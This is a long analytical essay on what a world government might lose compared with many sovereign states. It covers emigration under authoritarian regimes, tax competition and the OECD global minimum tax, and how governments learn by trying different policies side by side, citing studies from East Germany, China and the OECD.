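Stanford CDDRL's *Emigration Policy Under Authoritarianism and Incentives to Break the Law* describes research by Lueders on whether a policy of letting troublemakers emigrate worked. Lueders compared crime in counties that lost many people in 1984 with crime in counties that lost few, before and after the departures. Ordinary crime in the high-emigration counties fell by about 9 per cent relative to the others, which suggests that the government had exported some troublemakers. But attempts to cross the border illegally rose by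 more than 200 per cent. Applicants had often broken the law to convince officials that they were not worth keeping, and when this worked, their neighbours learned to do the same. Officials complained in an internal report that each approved departure usually produced one or two new applications.

Lueders's study is the best recent evidence for the safety valve and its limits. But the government chose who could leave, so the counties that lost many people may have differed in other ways, and crime is only a rough measure of opposition. Still, emigration seems to have reduced opposition for a few years at most.

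In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle its border fence with Austria, and on 11 September it let East Germans cross freely. Tens of thousands left within weeks. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, which suggests that emigration did not simply reduce discontent within East Germany. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Hirschman had argued that emigration in the 1950s and 1960s weakened East Germany's reformers and strengthened the regime. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), he concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in 1989. The whole country could watch people leave that year, whereas those who left in 1984 had done so quietly. Seeing them go encouraged others who wanted to leave. It also alarmed people who wanted to stay, and they now demanded reform. Some demonstrators chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying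 here".

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action* (2003), Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim used county data to test how emigration affected protest in East Germany in 1989. Protest increased with emigration up to a point, then declined in the counties that lost the most people. They argue that departures show everyone how widespread discontent is, but also remove the friends and colleagues who would have protested together. This is almost the reverse of Schoppa's pattern, in which people protest least when leaving is possible but difficult. Both can be true, because Pfaff and Kim compared how many people left, while Schoppa was writing about how hard it is to leave, which in 1989 was much the same in every county.

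### Refuge depends on admission

West Germany regarded East Germans as its own citizens and took them in, an advantage few refugees have. In 1938 the Nazi government was eager for Jews to leave, though it seized most of their property first. But the Jews lacked a country that would admit them. That July, at President Roosevelt's invitation, delegates from 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss the refugees. One after another, they expressed sympathy and explained why their countries could take no more. The Australian delegate said that his country had no racial problem and did not want to import one. Only the Dominican Republic offered to take a large number, up to 100,000, but fewer than a thousand eventually settled there.

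More than half of Germany's Jews emigrated before the war, and many of them survived because some countries had admitted them. The existence of dozens of independent states did not guarantee refuge, but under a Nazi world state there would have been no other country to escape to.

Refuge remains scarce. The United Nations refugee agency counted 123.2 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2024, of whom 73.5 million were still inside their own countries. Another 42.7 million were refugees, and about two thirds of them lived in a neighbouring country. Governments resettled 188,800 refugees that year, fewer than one in 200. In 2025 the United States suspended its resettlement programme, then set a ceiling of 7,500 for the following fiscal year, down from 125,000. For most people refuge means crossing the nearest border, so their chances depend less on how many states exist than on whether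 a neighbouring one is safe and open.

Many people cannot leave their country. According to V-Dem, a research project that rates political institutions, 79 per cent of autocracies restrict their citizens' travel abroad, compared with 4 per cent of democracies. Money, education and ancestry matter too. Docquier and colleagues note that emigrants tend to be better educated than the people who stay. People in America paid for the tickets of up to half of Sweden's emigrants, and a labourer without such contacts had to find the fare himself. In Moldova, people with Romanian ancestors could get a Romanian passport, which made it much easier to work in Western Europe, while members of the Russian minority found it easier to go to Russia.

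Docquier and colleagues also note that ethnic minorities emigrate in disproportionate numbers, so some of the people who most need exit do use it. But prisoners cannot, and neither can someone who has to look after a sick parent.

### If there were no destination

All these studies compare places or periods in which leaving was easier with others in which it was harder, and none covers a world in which no one can leave. Residents of all the Swedish municipalities, for example, were equally free to emigrate to America, and the municipalities differed only in how many people had done so.

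The long-run estimate from Docquier and colleagues does not show how much worse, or better, a world state would behave. Taken at face value, it implies that a country with 5 per cent of its people in rich countries would score 6 to 7.5 points lower on democracy if none of them had left. But the estimate comes from a world in which rich democracies exist, and part of the gain probably comes from what emigrants learn there. A world state would remove the separate democracies as well as the emigration, and it might itself be democratic or despotic.

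East Germany behind the Wall is the closest example of a country without exit, but it was still far from one. West Germany lent it money on condition that it relaxed its rules, paid for the release of prisoners, and gave citizenship to anyone who got out. Hungary made the decision that finally let people leave in large numbers, and East Berlin could not overrule it. People under a world state would have no other country to go to and no other government to help them leave.

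A despotic world state also could not reduce opposition by deporting its critics or letting them leave. If Gest is right, the opposition would keep organisers and donors whom it now loses, but this would help it only if the government left them free to organise. East Germany could sell its political prisoners to the West, but a world government would have to release its own or keep them in prison.

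## Competition among governments for people and capital

Competition among governments can put pressure on them even when hardly anyone emigrates. Economists have explained this pressure in three ways, which rest on different assumptions and would not apply equally well under a global authority.

### Choosing where to live

If people's taxes depend on how much they say they want a park, they have a reason to claim they don't want one and then enjoy it anyway. The economist Tiebout (1956) addressed this old problem in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, arguing that people reveal which public services they want when they choose a town. A family with children picks a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course.

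His model assumes that people live on dividends, so no job ties them down, and that they can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that no town's services affect its neighbours and that each town has a best size. If 13,000 residents need 500 yards of beach and the town has 600, it cannot double its population and keep the same service. Towns below their best size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose them.

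Tiebout knew this was an extreme case. He accepted that the match between people and services gets worse as moving gets more expensive. He also accepted that some tasks need a larger authority because, for example, lax policing in one town harms its neighbors.

In Tiebout's model, each town offers a fixed package of taxes and services, and people move to the town that suits them best. Tiebout assumes that good managers or competition from other towns will keep costs down, so his model does more to explain how people find a government they like than how a bad government improves.

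The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, considers Tiebout's paper arguably the main intellectual foundation for the idea that countries should compete on tax. But the paper gives that idea little support. Tiebout wrote about local governments, thought his argument applied less strongly to American states, and did not challenge the pessimistic view of federal spending. Most of his assumptions do not hold between countries because of language, jobs and immigration law. A world state that let people live anywhere and left schools and parks to local governments might fit his model better than the present world does.

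Another common objection is that few people know much about their town's taxes. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* answers that a few well-informed movers are enough to make towns compete, as a few careful shoppers can keep prices down for everyone. It supports this with a survey of more than 500 households. This is a good reply as long as the town has to treat everyone alike, but if it can offer newcomers a special deal, the people who stay gain little.

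### Limiting a greedy government

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan assumed in *The Power to Tax* (1980) that a government wants as much revenue as it can get. They argued that it can take less when people and capital can move elsewhere.

Suppose a country has 100 units of taxable profit before any tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces that profit by s units. At a tax rate of t per cent, revenue is t(100 − st)/100, which is highest when t = 50/s. If capital cannot leave, a higher tax still discourages saving and investment, so let s be 1. A government that wants as much revenue as possible then sets a rate of 50 per cent and collects 25 units. If capital can also go abroad, s might be 4, and the revenue-maximising rate falls to 12.5 per cent, which brings in 6.25 units. In this example, a world state with the same aim would raise the rate from 12.5 to 50 per cent, because capital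 would have nowhere else to go.

Brennan and Buchanan therefore wanted to leave taxing powers with lower levels of government, and they regarded tax agreements between governments as a kind of cartel. But suppose the government is honest, and voters would choose a rate of 30 per cent if capital could not leave. Mobility then pushes the rate below what they want, and they lose the hospitals that the higher rate would have paid for. Much of the dispute over tax competition comes from different assumptions about the kind of government involved. A low tax rate also does not stop a ruler from stealing the revenue he collects.

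The evidence on whether decentralisation limits the size of government is mixed. In *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), Wallace Oates compared 43 countries and found no clear link between centralisation and the size of the public sector. Jonathan Rodden's *Reviving Leviathan* (2003) helps to explain why, by following countries over time and separating local governments that raise their own taxes from those that rely on grants. Decentralisation was associated with smaller government where local governments had wide powers to tax, but government grew faster where grants funded more of the spending. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's theory, since local governments have no need to compete for taxpayers when they spend money from the central government. But smaller government is not necessarily better, and few countries give local governments such wide tax powers.

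In *Taxation and Migration*, a review of the research, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020) found that taxes strongly affect where some high earners live, especially those whose skills are useful anywhere. In 1991 Denmark introduced a low flat tax for highly paid foreigners during their first three years there. The number of foreigners who earned enough to qualify roughly doubled relative to the number who earned slightly too little. A country's own citizens respond much less. When a country lets top earners keep 1 per cent more of their income, the number of the most productive foreign inventors there rises by about 1 per cent, but the number of its own such inventors who stay rises by only about 0.03 per cent.

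Kleven and colleagues warn that such figures vary with the size of the jurisdiction and with whether governments coordinate their taxes. A tax that applied everywhere would give nobody a reason to move. Denmark's scheme is also an example of the special deal for newcomers, since Danes on the same salary kept paying the ordinary rates.

### Comparing governments without moving

Yardstick competition, the remaining mechanism, doesn't require anyone to move. Voters see their tax bill but not the reasons for it. The bill is θ + w, where θ is costs outside the government's control, such as fuel, and w is waste. A bill of 110 could be the result of expensive fuel or an incompetent governor. If a neighbouring state has the same θ and charges 104, voters can conclude from the difference that their own government wastes at least 6.

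In a footnote, Tiebout comes close to the idea that voters can judge their government by comparing it with its neighbours. He remarks that a city manager whose costs exceed those of similar towns will lose his job, since anyone can look up what the other towns spend. The comparison disciplines a government only if the neighbours face similar conditions, voters know about the neighbours, and voters can punish their own rulers. It also reveals only differences, so it misses waste when a government and its neighbours are equally wasteful.

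Timothy Besley and Anne Case tested the theory in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995), using data on American states from 1960 to 1988. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose the next election, but the risk was smaller if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. States also tended to follow their neighbours' tax changes when the governor could run again, but not when a term limit prevented it. If governors were only afraid of losing businesses to other states, those in their last term should have followed their neighbours as well.

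In 2005, Maarten Allers and Paul Elhorst found a similar pattern in the Netherlands, where a municipality's property tax was 3.5 per cent higher if its neighbours' taxes were 10 per cent higher. But neighbours often face the same recession or rise in costs, and the similar tax changes that result can look like imitation. Teemu Lyytikäinen (2012) avoided this problem by studying a Finnish reform that forced some municipalities to raise their property tax. Their neighbours did not raise theirs in response. He concluded that the usual methods exaggerate how much governments react to one another. Yardstick competition therefore probably exists in some places but is weaker than the early studies suggest.

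Voters could not compare a global authority with a similar government elsewhere. They could compare its performance with its own record, but if costs had risen everywhere, they could not tell whether the cause was bad luck or waste. They could still compare national governments on matters outside the authority's mandate, so if it dealt only with weapons, parents in Portugal could compare their schools with Spain's.

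### Who gains from competition

Governments compete for the people who can leave. In *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (2019), Peter Egger, Sergey Nigai and Nora Strecker found that after 1994 globalisation raised the labour tax burden of the middle class in rich countries, while the top 1 per cent of workers got a cut of between 0.59 and 1.45 percentage points. Hirschman complained in 1978 that the threat of capital flight could block necessary reforms.

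Governments can also undercut one another until all are worse off, which critics call a race to the bottom. Suppose two countries each host 100 in profits and tax them at 20 per cent, so each collects 20. If one cuts its rate to 15 per cent and attracts 60 of the other's profits, it collects 24 and the other only 8. The other then cuts its rate too, the profits go back, and each collects 15. A country that returns to 20 per cent alone risks losing profits again. The same reasoning applies to safety rules or pollution limits if firms move to where the rules are weakest.

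The worldwide average corporate tax rate fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to under 24 per cent in recent years, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. Defenders of competition can point out that revenue did not collapse. In OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, corporate tax brought in about 2 per cent of national income in 1965 and about 3 per cent in 2019, partly because governments closed exemptions as they cut rates. Standards don't always fall either. David Vogel showed in *Trading Up* (1995) that carmakers adapted to California's strict emissions rules to sell there, and other states then adopted similar rules. Hirschman thought that a small state could keep its people by offering them good public services, a kind of competition few would object to.

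Defenders also argue that workers bear much of the cost of taxing capital. If investors can earn the same return elsewhere, a small country that taxes them heavily gets fewer factories and lower wages. This argument is strong for factories, but much of the competition is for profits that companies can move on paper. An American company can register a patent in Bermuda while its engineers stay in California, and Bermuda does not need better courts or roads to attract it. Economists disagree about how much profit moves this way. According to World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment*, studies of individual firms find that reported profits fall by a little over 1 per cent for each percentage-point increase in the tax rate, whereas studies of whole countries find much larger falls. The more profit moves this way, the less tax competition has to do with the quality of government.

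### Competition that nobody chose

Over a longer period, competition might change much more than tax rates. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights against them over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. People never chose this for humanity, and nobody at the time could have organised such a choice.

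In one of his hypothetical examples, digital minds that can copy and modify themselves might compete for work until they had lost every trait that didn't help them do it, possibly including consciousness. In another, settlers in space might give way to others who use every resource to reproduce and claim more space.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such an outcome:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people don't want.
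- Strong coordination between states could do the same without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot a day, with no outside authority to police them.
- A strong advantage for defence would let a society ignore its competitors. Remote islands protected some hunter-gatherers in this way until farmers learned to cross the sea.

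If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these are missing, its probability is at least the product of the chances that each will be missing, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are missing too. Chances of 80, 70 and 60 per cent, for example, give a minimum of about 34 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption of inevitability. Societies keep up many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, and Assadi gives the example of countries that restrict nuclear power more than coal or gas. He replies that such practices can persist now because people are far richer than subsistence and technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate every harmful habit. Both conditions may eventually end.

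Assadi does not argue that an evolutionary future would be bad. Competition helped produce the modern world, including most of what is good in it, and a defender of rival states could reasonably prefer the record of competition to the plans of a single government. In Assadi's scheme, a world government makes choice possible, but its leaders make the choices. They would also need a very broad mandate, because nobody can list in advance every practice that might bring an unwanted advantage. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government raises the risk of global tyranny, and he suggests in a note that coordination between states may be more promising.

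### The global minimum tax

The most ambitious recent attempt to limit competition without a global authority is the 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals, known as Pillar Two. More than 135 countries agreed to the plan in 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The tax applies to groups with yearly revenue above €750 million and works even if a tax haven refuses to take part.

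Suppose a German company earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 per cent. The rules first exclude an amount based on the company's staff and physical assets there, say €20 million. The 10-point gap between the haven's rate and the 15 per cent minimum then applies to the other €80 million, which gives a top-up tax of €8 million. The haven has the first right to collect it. If it doesn't, Germany can, and if Germany doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. The haven's low rate therefore no longer saves the company this €8 million. Once enough large economies have adopted the rules, a haven that doesn't collect the tax loses the money to another government, so it does better to collect it itself.

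Countries can still compete above 15 per cent, and the exclusion leaves them some room to compete below it for real factories and jobs. Somin nevertheless objected in his article for the Cato Institute that the tax would suppress valuable competition and destroy more wealth than it raised. He also thought the plan was unlikely to succeed without a world government, or at least an international body powerful enough to compel states.

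He was partly wrong about that. Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that more than 60 countries and territories had put the rules into effect. The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue. The OECD (2026) separately projects that it will narrow the gaps between countries' effective tax rates by 19 to 25 per cent and reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 per cent.

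Supporters also have some early evidence against Somin's warning about lost wealth. The OECD study *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it, before and after the tax began. Those above it paid higher effective rates but showed little sign of cutting investment or jobs.

Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, replies that one year is too short to tell. He is probably right, because companies plan investments well ahead. Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, predicts that investment will eventually fall by about 8 per cent, based on the OECD's estimate that effective rates rose by 1.7 percentage points and other research on how investment responds to tax. He adds that the revenue was only about a third of what the OECD had projected in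 2023, and that countries could have taxed their own multinationals without a global scheme, as the United States did from 2017. But a smaller country that tried this alone would give its companies a reason to move their headquarters, which the common rules are meant to prevent.

Somin was right to expect trouble with the United States. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened retaliation against countries that applied top-up taxes to American companies. In January 2026 the 147 countries then involved accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. According to Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package released* (2026), for fiscal years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent can opt out of the two backstop taxes that other countries collect when a haven does not. They still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits earned within its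 own borders.

The American minimum tax is weaker than the global one it replaces. Milin and Georges (2026), in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, put its rate at 12.6 to 14 per cent and say it applies to a company's foreign profits as a whole. In their example, a company earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, it owes another $15 in the second country. If the American system also had a 15 per cent rate, the company would owe only $10, because the high tax in one country offsets the low tax in the other. A haven that declines to collect the tax can therefore once again lower an American company's total tax bill.

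Milin and Georges, who write for a coalition that campaigns against corporate tax avoidance, still prefer this compromise to having no minimum tax. Their view that the days of runaway tax competition are over seems premature. Only the United States qualifies for the arrangement so far, but other countries can apply in 2027 and 2028, and a review of whether it has encouraged profit shifting is due by 2029.

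In late 2026 several low-tax countries are benefiting from the OECD's top-up corporate tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey's treasury chief says that fewer than 10 per cent of multinational companies are leaving the island because of the higher tax. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives and looser regulation instead. They could afford to, since the tax gives them new money to spend on attracting firms.

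States have set a floor for tax competition without a common ruler, though the most powerful of them negotiated its own terms. The method works because another government can later collect the tax that a haven leaves uncollected, a remedy that a ban on engineered germs would lack.

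## Learning from different institutions tried side by side

Separate governments can learn from one another when their policies differ. Suppose one country supports its unemployed for as long as they need it, while another stops paying after two years but offers training. Each can see how the other's system works, even if nobody moves between them and no voter punishes either government. A global authority that set one rule for everybody would learn only how that rule worked.

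The argument has four premises:

- Good institutions are hard to predict. Before a country tries a new pension system or a new way of appointing judges, experts disagree about how well it will work.
- Trials reveal how good an institution is, at least after some years.
- The trials differ. Ten governments that all try the same thing learn about one thing.
- Other governments copy what works. If they don't, only the people who happen to live under the best institution benefit from it.

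### How much variety is worth

Suppose every country trains its teachers in its own way and pupils' test scores depend on the training. Across all the systems people might devise, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of systems score between 480 and 520. Nobody can tell in advance which systems are good.

If the world has a single system, its expected score is 500. If two countries try different systems and everyone then adopts the better one, the expected score is 511, because the better of two independent draws is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, which gives an expected score of 531. For the best of 200, roughly the number of countries in the world, the figures are 2.75 and 555.

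Real countries don't choose independently, since their officials read the same research and attend the same conferences. Suppose the results of any two countries have a correlation of r. A part shared by all countries then accounts for a fraction r of the variance in each country's result, and a part specific to that country accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Picking the best country gains nothing from the shared part, so the gain is √(1 − r) times what it would be if countries chose independently.

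| Number of trials | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.94 | 1.37 | 0.87 |

At r = 0.75, 200 countries gain 1.37 standard deviations, which is less than ten independent regions would gain. Doubling the number of countries from 100 to 200 adds only about 0.12 at that level of correlation, while lowering r to 0.5 adds 0.57. The number of states therefore matters less than how much they differ. This is a problem for defenders of a world of states, because people could in principle learn more from ten provinces of a world state than from 200 sovereign countries that all do much the same. That would require the provinces to differ and their common government to allow it.

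The calculation favors the learning argument because it assumes that people can tell which system is best and that everyone adopts it. If luck affects scores as much as the systems do, the system that appears best of ten is on average only 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, because part of its lead is luck. If nobody adopts the best system, the world average stays at 500 however many systems there are, and children in the worst of ten countries can expect to score 469.

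A single government could try ten systems one after another. But if each system needs ten years to show results, this takes a century.

### Leaving the experiment to the neighbours

In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". But states may prefer to leave the experiments to others, because a new policy costs money and may fail, while a neighbour's successful policy can be copied for free.

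*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models this problem. Suppose a successful policy is worth 1 to a district, and a trial costs 1/4 and succeeds one time in three. A district on its own expects a benefit of 1/3, which is more than the cost, so it runs the trial. If a neighbour with the same needs is already running one, the district's own trial makes a difference only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. The expected benefit is now less than the cost, so the district waits, even though a second trial would have been worth about 0.44 to the two districts together.

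Districts with different needs have less reason to wait, because a neighbour's policy suits them less well. With these numbers, a district runs its own trial if the poor fit of its neighbour's policy would reduce the value of a success by at least a quarter.

Callander and Harstad find that governments may deliberately choose policies their neighbours won't want to copy. If a district expects its neighbour to wait and copy a moderate health reform, it can choose a more extreme one, which leaves the neighbour to run its own trial. Both districts end up testing policies they like less than their first choice. They would do better to test policies closer together, so that each could use the other's success.

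This complicates the example of the teachers. Countries learn most when they try different things that would also work elsewhere, but in this model the trials are too far apart to be much use to the neighbours.

A central government might help by announcing that once the trials are over, it will impose one district's policy on all of them. A district that doesn't want its neighbour's policy then has a reason to run a trial and to choose something moderate enough to win. In Callander and Harstad's model, this can work for two districts if most trials fail. But leaving the districts alone is always better once there are at least 1/p of them, where p is a trial's chance of success. For 200 countries, imposing the winner could be better only if fewer than one trial in 200 succeeded. A benevolent central government that could tell each district which trial to run would do better than either arrangement,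 but Callander and Harstad assume a clumsier one.

Central governments may also experiment more than local ones. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, compares local governments with a central government that must use the same policy everywhere. The central government takes account of what every region would learn, so it experiments more if the regions are sufficiently alike. The more regions there are, the less alike they need to be for this to hold.

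However, Strumpf counts the same new policy tried in every region as many experiments. For someone looking for the best of several institutions, this tests only one of them, and if it fails, it fails everywhere. When Strumpf adds another new policy to the model, local governments may experiment more than the central one, because each learns more by trying something its neighbour isn't trying.

Models that include elections and politicians' careers give mixed results too. Cai and Treisman (2009) find that elections usually lead central governments to experiment too much and local ones too little. In the model in Cheng and Li's *Laboratories of Democracy* (2019), local politicians trying to build reputations try more varied policies than national politicians do, but people learn more from them only if the districts are similar enough. Brandeis was therefore right only under certain conditions.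 Separate governments probably run too few trials, but they are more likely than a central government to try several policies at once.

There is better evidence that governments copy one another. Strumpf reports that ten American states copied a Californian trade law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typing errors, which suggests they had not studied it closely. Callander and Harstad cite more encouraging research by Buera, Monge-Naranjo and Primiceri, who found that learning from similar countries explains most of the move towards market policies in the late twentieth century. Some historians think the states of early modern Europe learned from one another in a similar way.

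### China's policy trials

A single government can run many trials if it lets its regions differ, and few governments have done so on China's scale. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used nearly 20,000 official documents to identify 633 trials that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. Typically a ministry announced a policy, some provinces, cities or counties tried it, and the government later decided whether to extend it nationwide. Carbon trading, for example, began in seven places in 2011 and went national ten years later, while a scheme to insure farmers against catastrophes ended after trials in 14 provinces. About 46 per cent of the trials never led to a national policy.

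But the trials made the policies look better than they were. In 81 per cent of them, the places that took part were richer on average than those that didn't. Local officials wanted the trials to succeed, because taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22 per cent higher chance of promotion. They spent about 5 per cent more on the relevant services during a trial, but there was no such increase when the policy went national. Favouritism also affected where trials were held. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 29 per cent more trials.

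Beijing did not fully correct for these biases. If a county in a trial happened to double its income from land in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy. Wang and Yang estimate that once policies went national, their effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller than in the trials.

A reform that gave counties more control over their finances shows how this could mislead. It helped richer counties and harmed poorer ones, and the early trials were mostly in richer counties. But the government later extended the trials to poorer counties and never adopted the reform nationally. That was probably sensible, since Wang and Yang project that its average national effect would have been about zero.

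Independent countries are not a representative sample either, and their leaders also like to exaggerate their successes. But a foreign government has less reason to believe those claims than a ministry has to believe in its own project. Wang and Yang also note that the American states that lead in policy innovation are much closer to representative than China's trial sites.

In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 Chinese policies from 2004 to 2020 and found that 82 per cent of the policies in local governments' portfolios had started locally. Until 2013, officials who pioneered new policies were more likely to win promotion. After that, promotion went to those who carried out central policies most actively. The share of top-down policies rose by 40 per cent, and local governments repeated the details of central policies more than twice as often.

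Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in a shorter account of the same research, report that top-down industrial policies fit local industry and investment 18 to 22 per cent less well. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to. Centralisation also had a benefit. Officials competing for the same promotion had avoided copying one another's successes, but they no longer had this reason to avoid a policy once it came from Beijing. By a rough estimate, the losses from centralisation were still more than four times the gains. This estimate concerns industrial policy and leaves out other possible gains, such as national security.

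China kept its local governments after 2013, but Beijing seems to have reduced their experiments largely by changing what it rewarded. A global authority could likewise keep all its provinces and still lose much of what it could have learned from them.

Some of China's most important trials also took place without permission. According to Chen, Li and Zhu (2024), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials began many reforms without Beijing's endorsement, and some in defiance of explicit bans. The land reform of the late 1970s is a prominent example. A government able to watch everyone, as in Bostrom's extreme case, might have stopped such reforms before they produced any results.

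China's leaders could also look abroad. Shenzhen, their best-known experimental zone, borders Hong Kong, which was then a British colony with a market economy. China's experience is therefore good evidence that a single authority can run useful trials, but weaker evidence that it could do so with no other country to learn from.

### When many countries do the same thing

Sovereign states often try similar policies even when no one forces them to. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that national policies on medicine, finance, schools, aviation, nuclear power and pandemics have converged. He suggests that officials and experts around the world increasingly belong to one community and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus. Treaties can also make policies more alike, as the long international prohibition of drugs has done.

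Convergence is welcome once the results are known, because the trials are meant to let governments copy what works. If governments settle on the same policy before anyone knows how well it works, convergence is a loss. In the calculation above, this means r is already high when the trials begin.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows that many countries may produce few distinct trials. *Suit the Remedy to the Case* reports that more than 190 countries or regions issued over 13,000 policies to control the disease, and sorts them into three broad kinds: measures for dealing with cases, such as testing and tracing; personal precautions, such as masks; and limits on contact, such as lockdowns. Imai, Gaythorpe and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Adoption and impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* that countries across the world were already using school closures, remote working and quarantine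 by the start of April 2020, although comparatively little research had examined how these measures affected this disease. Countries had some reason to expect them to work, because the same measures had reduced the spread of pandemic influenza. But as a result, many countries ran similar trials at the same time.

A count of policies does not measure how alike they were, and countries did differ. New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus, while Sweden kept its schools open for younger children and relied more on advice than most of its neighbours did. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing of peak daily incidence* points out that governments also applied the same measure with different intensity, which makes their results hard to compare. A school closure might last two weeks in one country and most of a year in another.

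Results did not always transfer between countries either. In *Estimating and explaining cross-country variation in the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Banholzer, Feuerriegel and Vach (2022) studied 40 countries in the first wave and estimate that such measures worked substantially better in Switzerland, New Zealand and Iceland than in Singapore, South Africa and France. Countries could therefore find it harder to learn from one another because they had tried measures that were too similar or because their circumstances differed too much.

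If states already behave so similarly, a global authority would take away less learning than the number of states suggests, but it could still take away a great deal. Even at r = 0.9, the best of 200 countries is 0.87 standard deviations above the average, and a single worldwide policy would remove that gain. Exceptions are especially valuable when nearly everyone agrees. Sweden did not need other countries' permission to keep its schools open. A world health authority that relied on the same experts as everyone else might well have closed them, and researchers would have lost one of their most useful comparisons.

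### Decay without competitors

In his post, Hanson mainly worries that a world government would "rot". Life on Earth has become more varied over time, but individual organisms age and die. Industries with many firms keep innovating, but older firms tend to grow more slowly. Empires rise and then fall. He asks whether global governance will be like a competitive industry, which renews itself, or like one ageing firm.

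Software shows most clearly how decay might happen. Programmers add features haphazardly, parts that were once separate come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder to make. A thorough tidying helps for a while, but almost every large program is eventually replaced by one written from scratch. Hanson thinks legal systems also become more tangled and harder to change, unless someone simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

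A country with a decaying legal system can borrow from one that works better. The people of a world state would have no other country to borrow from, and they could hardly set up a second world government to test whether it worked better, as a company can write new software while the old version is still running.

Some of Hanson's analogies are weak. He cites research showing that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, even if its growth slows. Many empires also had rivals that helped bring them down, so a decayed world state might last longer. His most relevant evidence, which he added to the post later, is a 2023 study in which Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. But those states were far less able to reform themselves than modern governments are.

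Hanson leaves the question open, asking whether keeping global institutions very simple and modular would be enough. An enforcement regime with a short list of prohibitions would have fewer laws to get tangled than a world state. But if its inspectors became careless, it would be failing at its only job, and people would have no competing inspectorate to show them how much better the inspectors could do.

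### Only one global authority

The provinces of a world state could test different school or pension systems, but not different versions of the global authority, because it would have only one supreme court and one way of choosing its leaders.

Biologists who study how global institutions could evolve face a similar problem. In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) study cultural group selection, in which useful customs and institutions spread because the groups that have them do better than others. Fierce competition between gangs of lobster fishers, for example, seems to have made the members of each gang cooperate more. Good global institutions could evolve in the same way only if there were many global societies, each perhaps in control of its own planet, but Waring and colleagues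 write that "we have only one patch".

Selection is slow even among states. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 nations, with a generation time of about 250 years. At that rate, fewer than one is replaced each year. By comparison, the world has an estimated 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, so more than 15 million must close each year. If governments improved only because bad ones died out, improvement would take a very long time, so most of it has to come from people who notice what other governments do and copy the good parts.

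Waring and colleagues, who worry about climate change and other global environmental problems, argue that competition rewards groups for extracting resources and makes global cooperation harder. They therefore do not see competition between states as a protection, and their argument is not a defence of the present world. But it does suggest that the founders of a global authority could not count on competition to correct their mistakes, and would have to rely on foresight and on rules that let later generations change the design.

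Foresight may achieve more than this theory suggests. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that existing models of how groups come to manage their environment leave it out, and they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a global rule that has already emerged. The founders could also learn from smaller bodies. Euratom inspects nuclear material in the European Union, and a joint agency does so in Argentina and Brazil. The founders could compare the two before designing a worldwide inspectorate, though neither has had to enforce a ban on a state that had no other authority to turn to.

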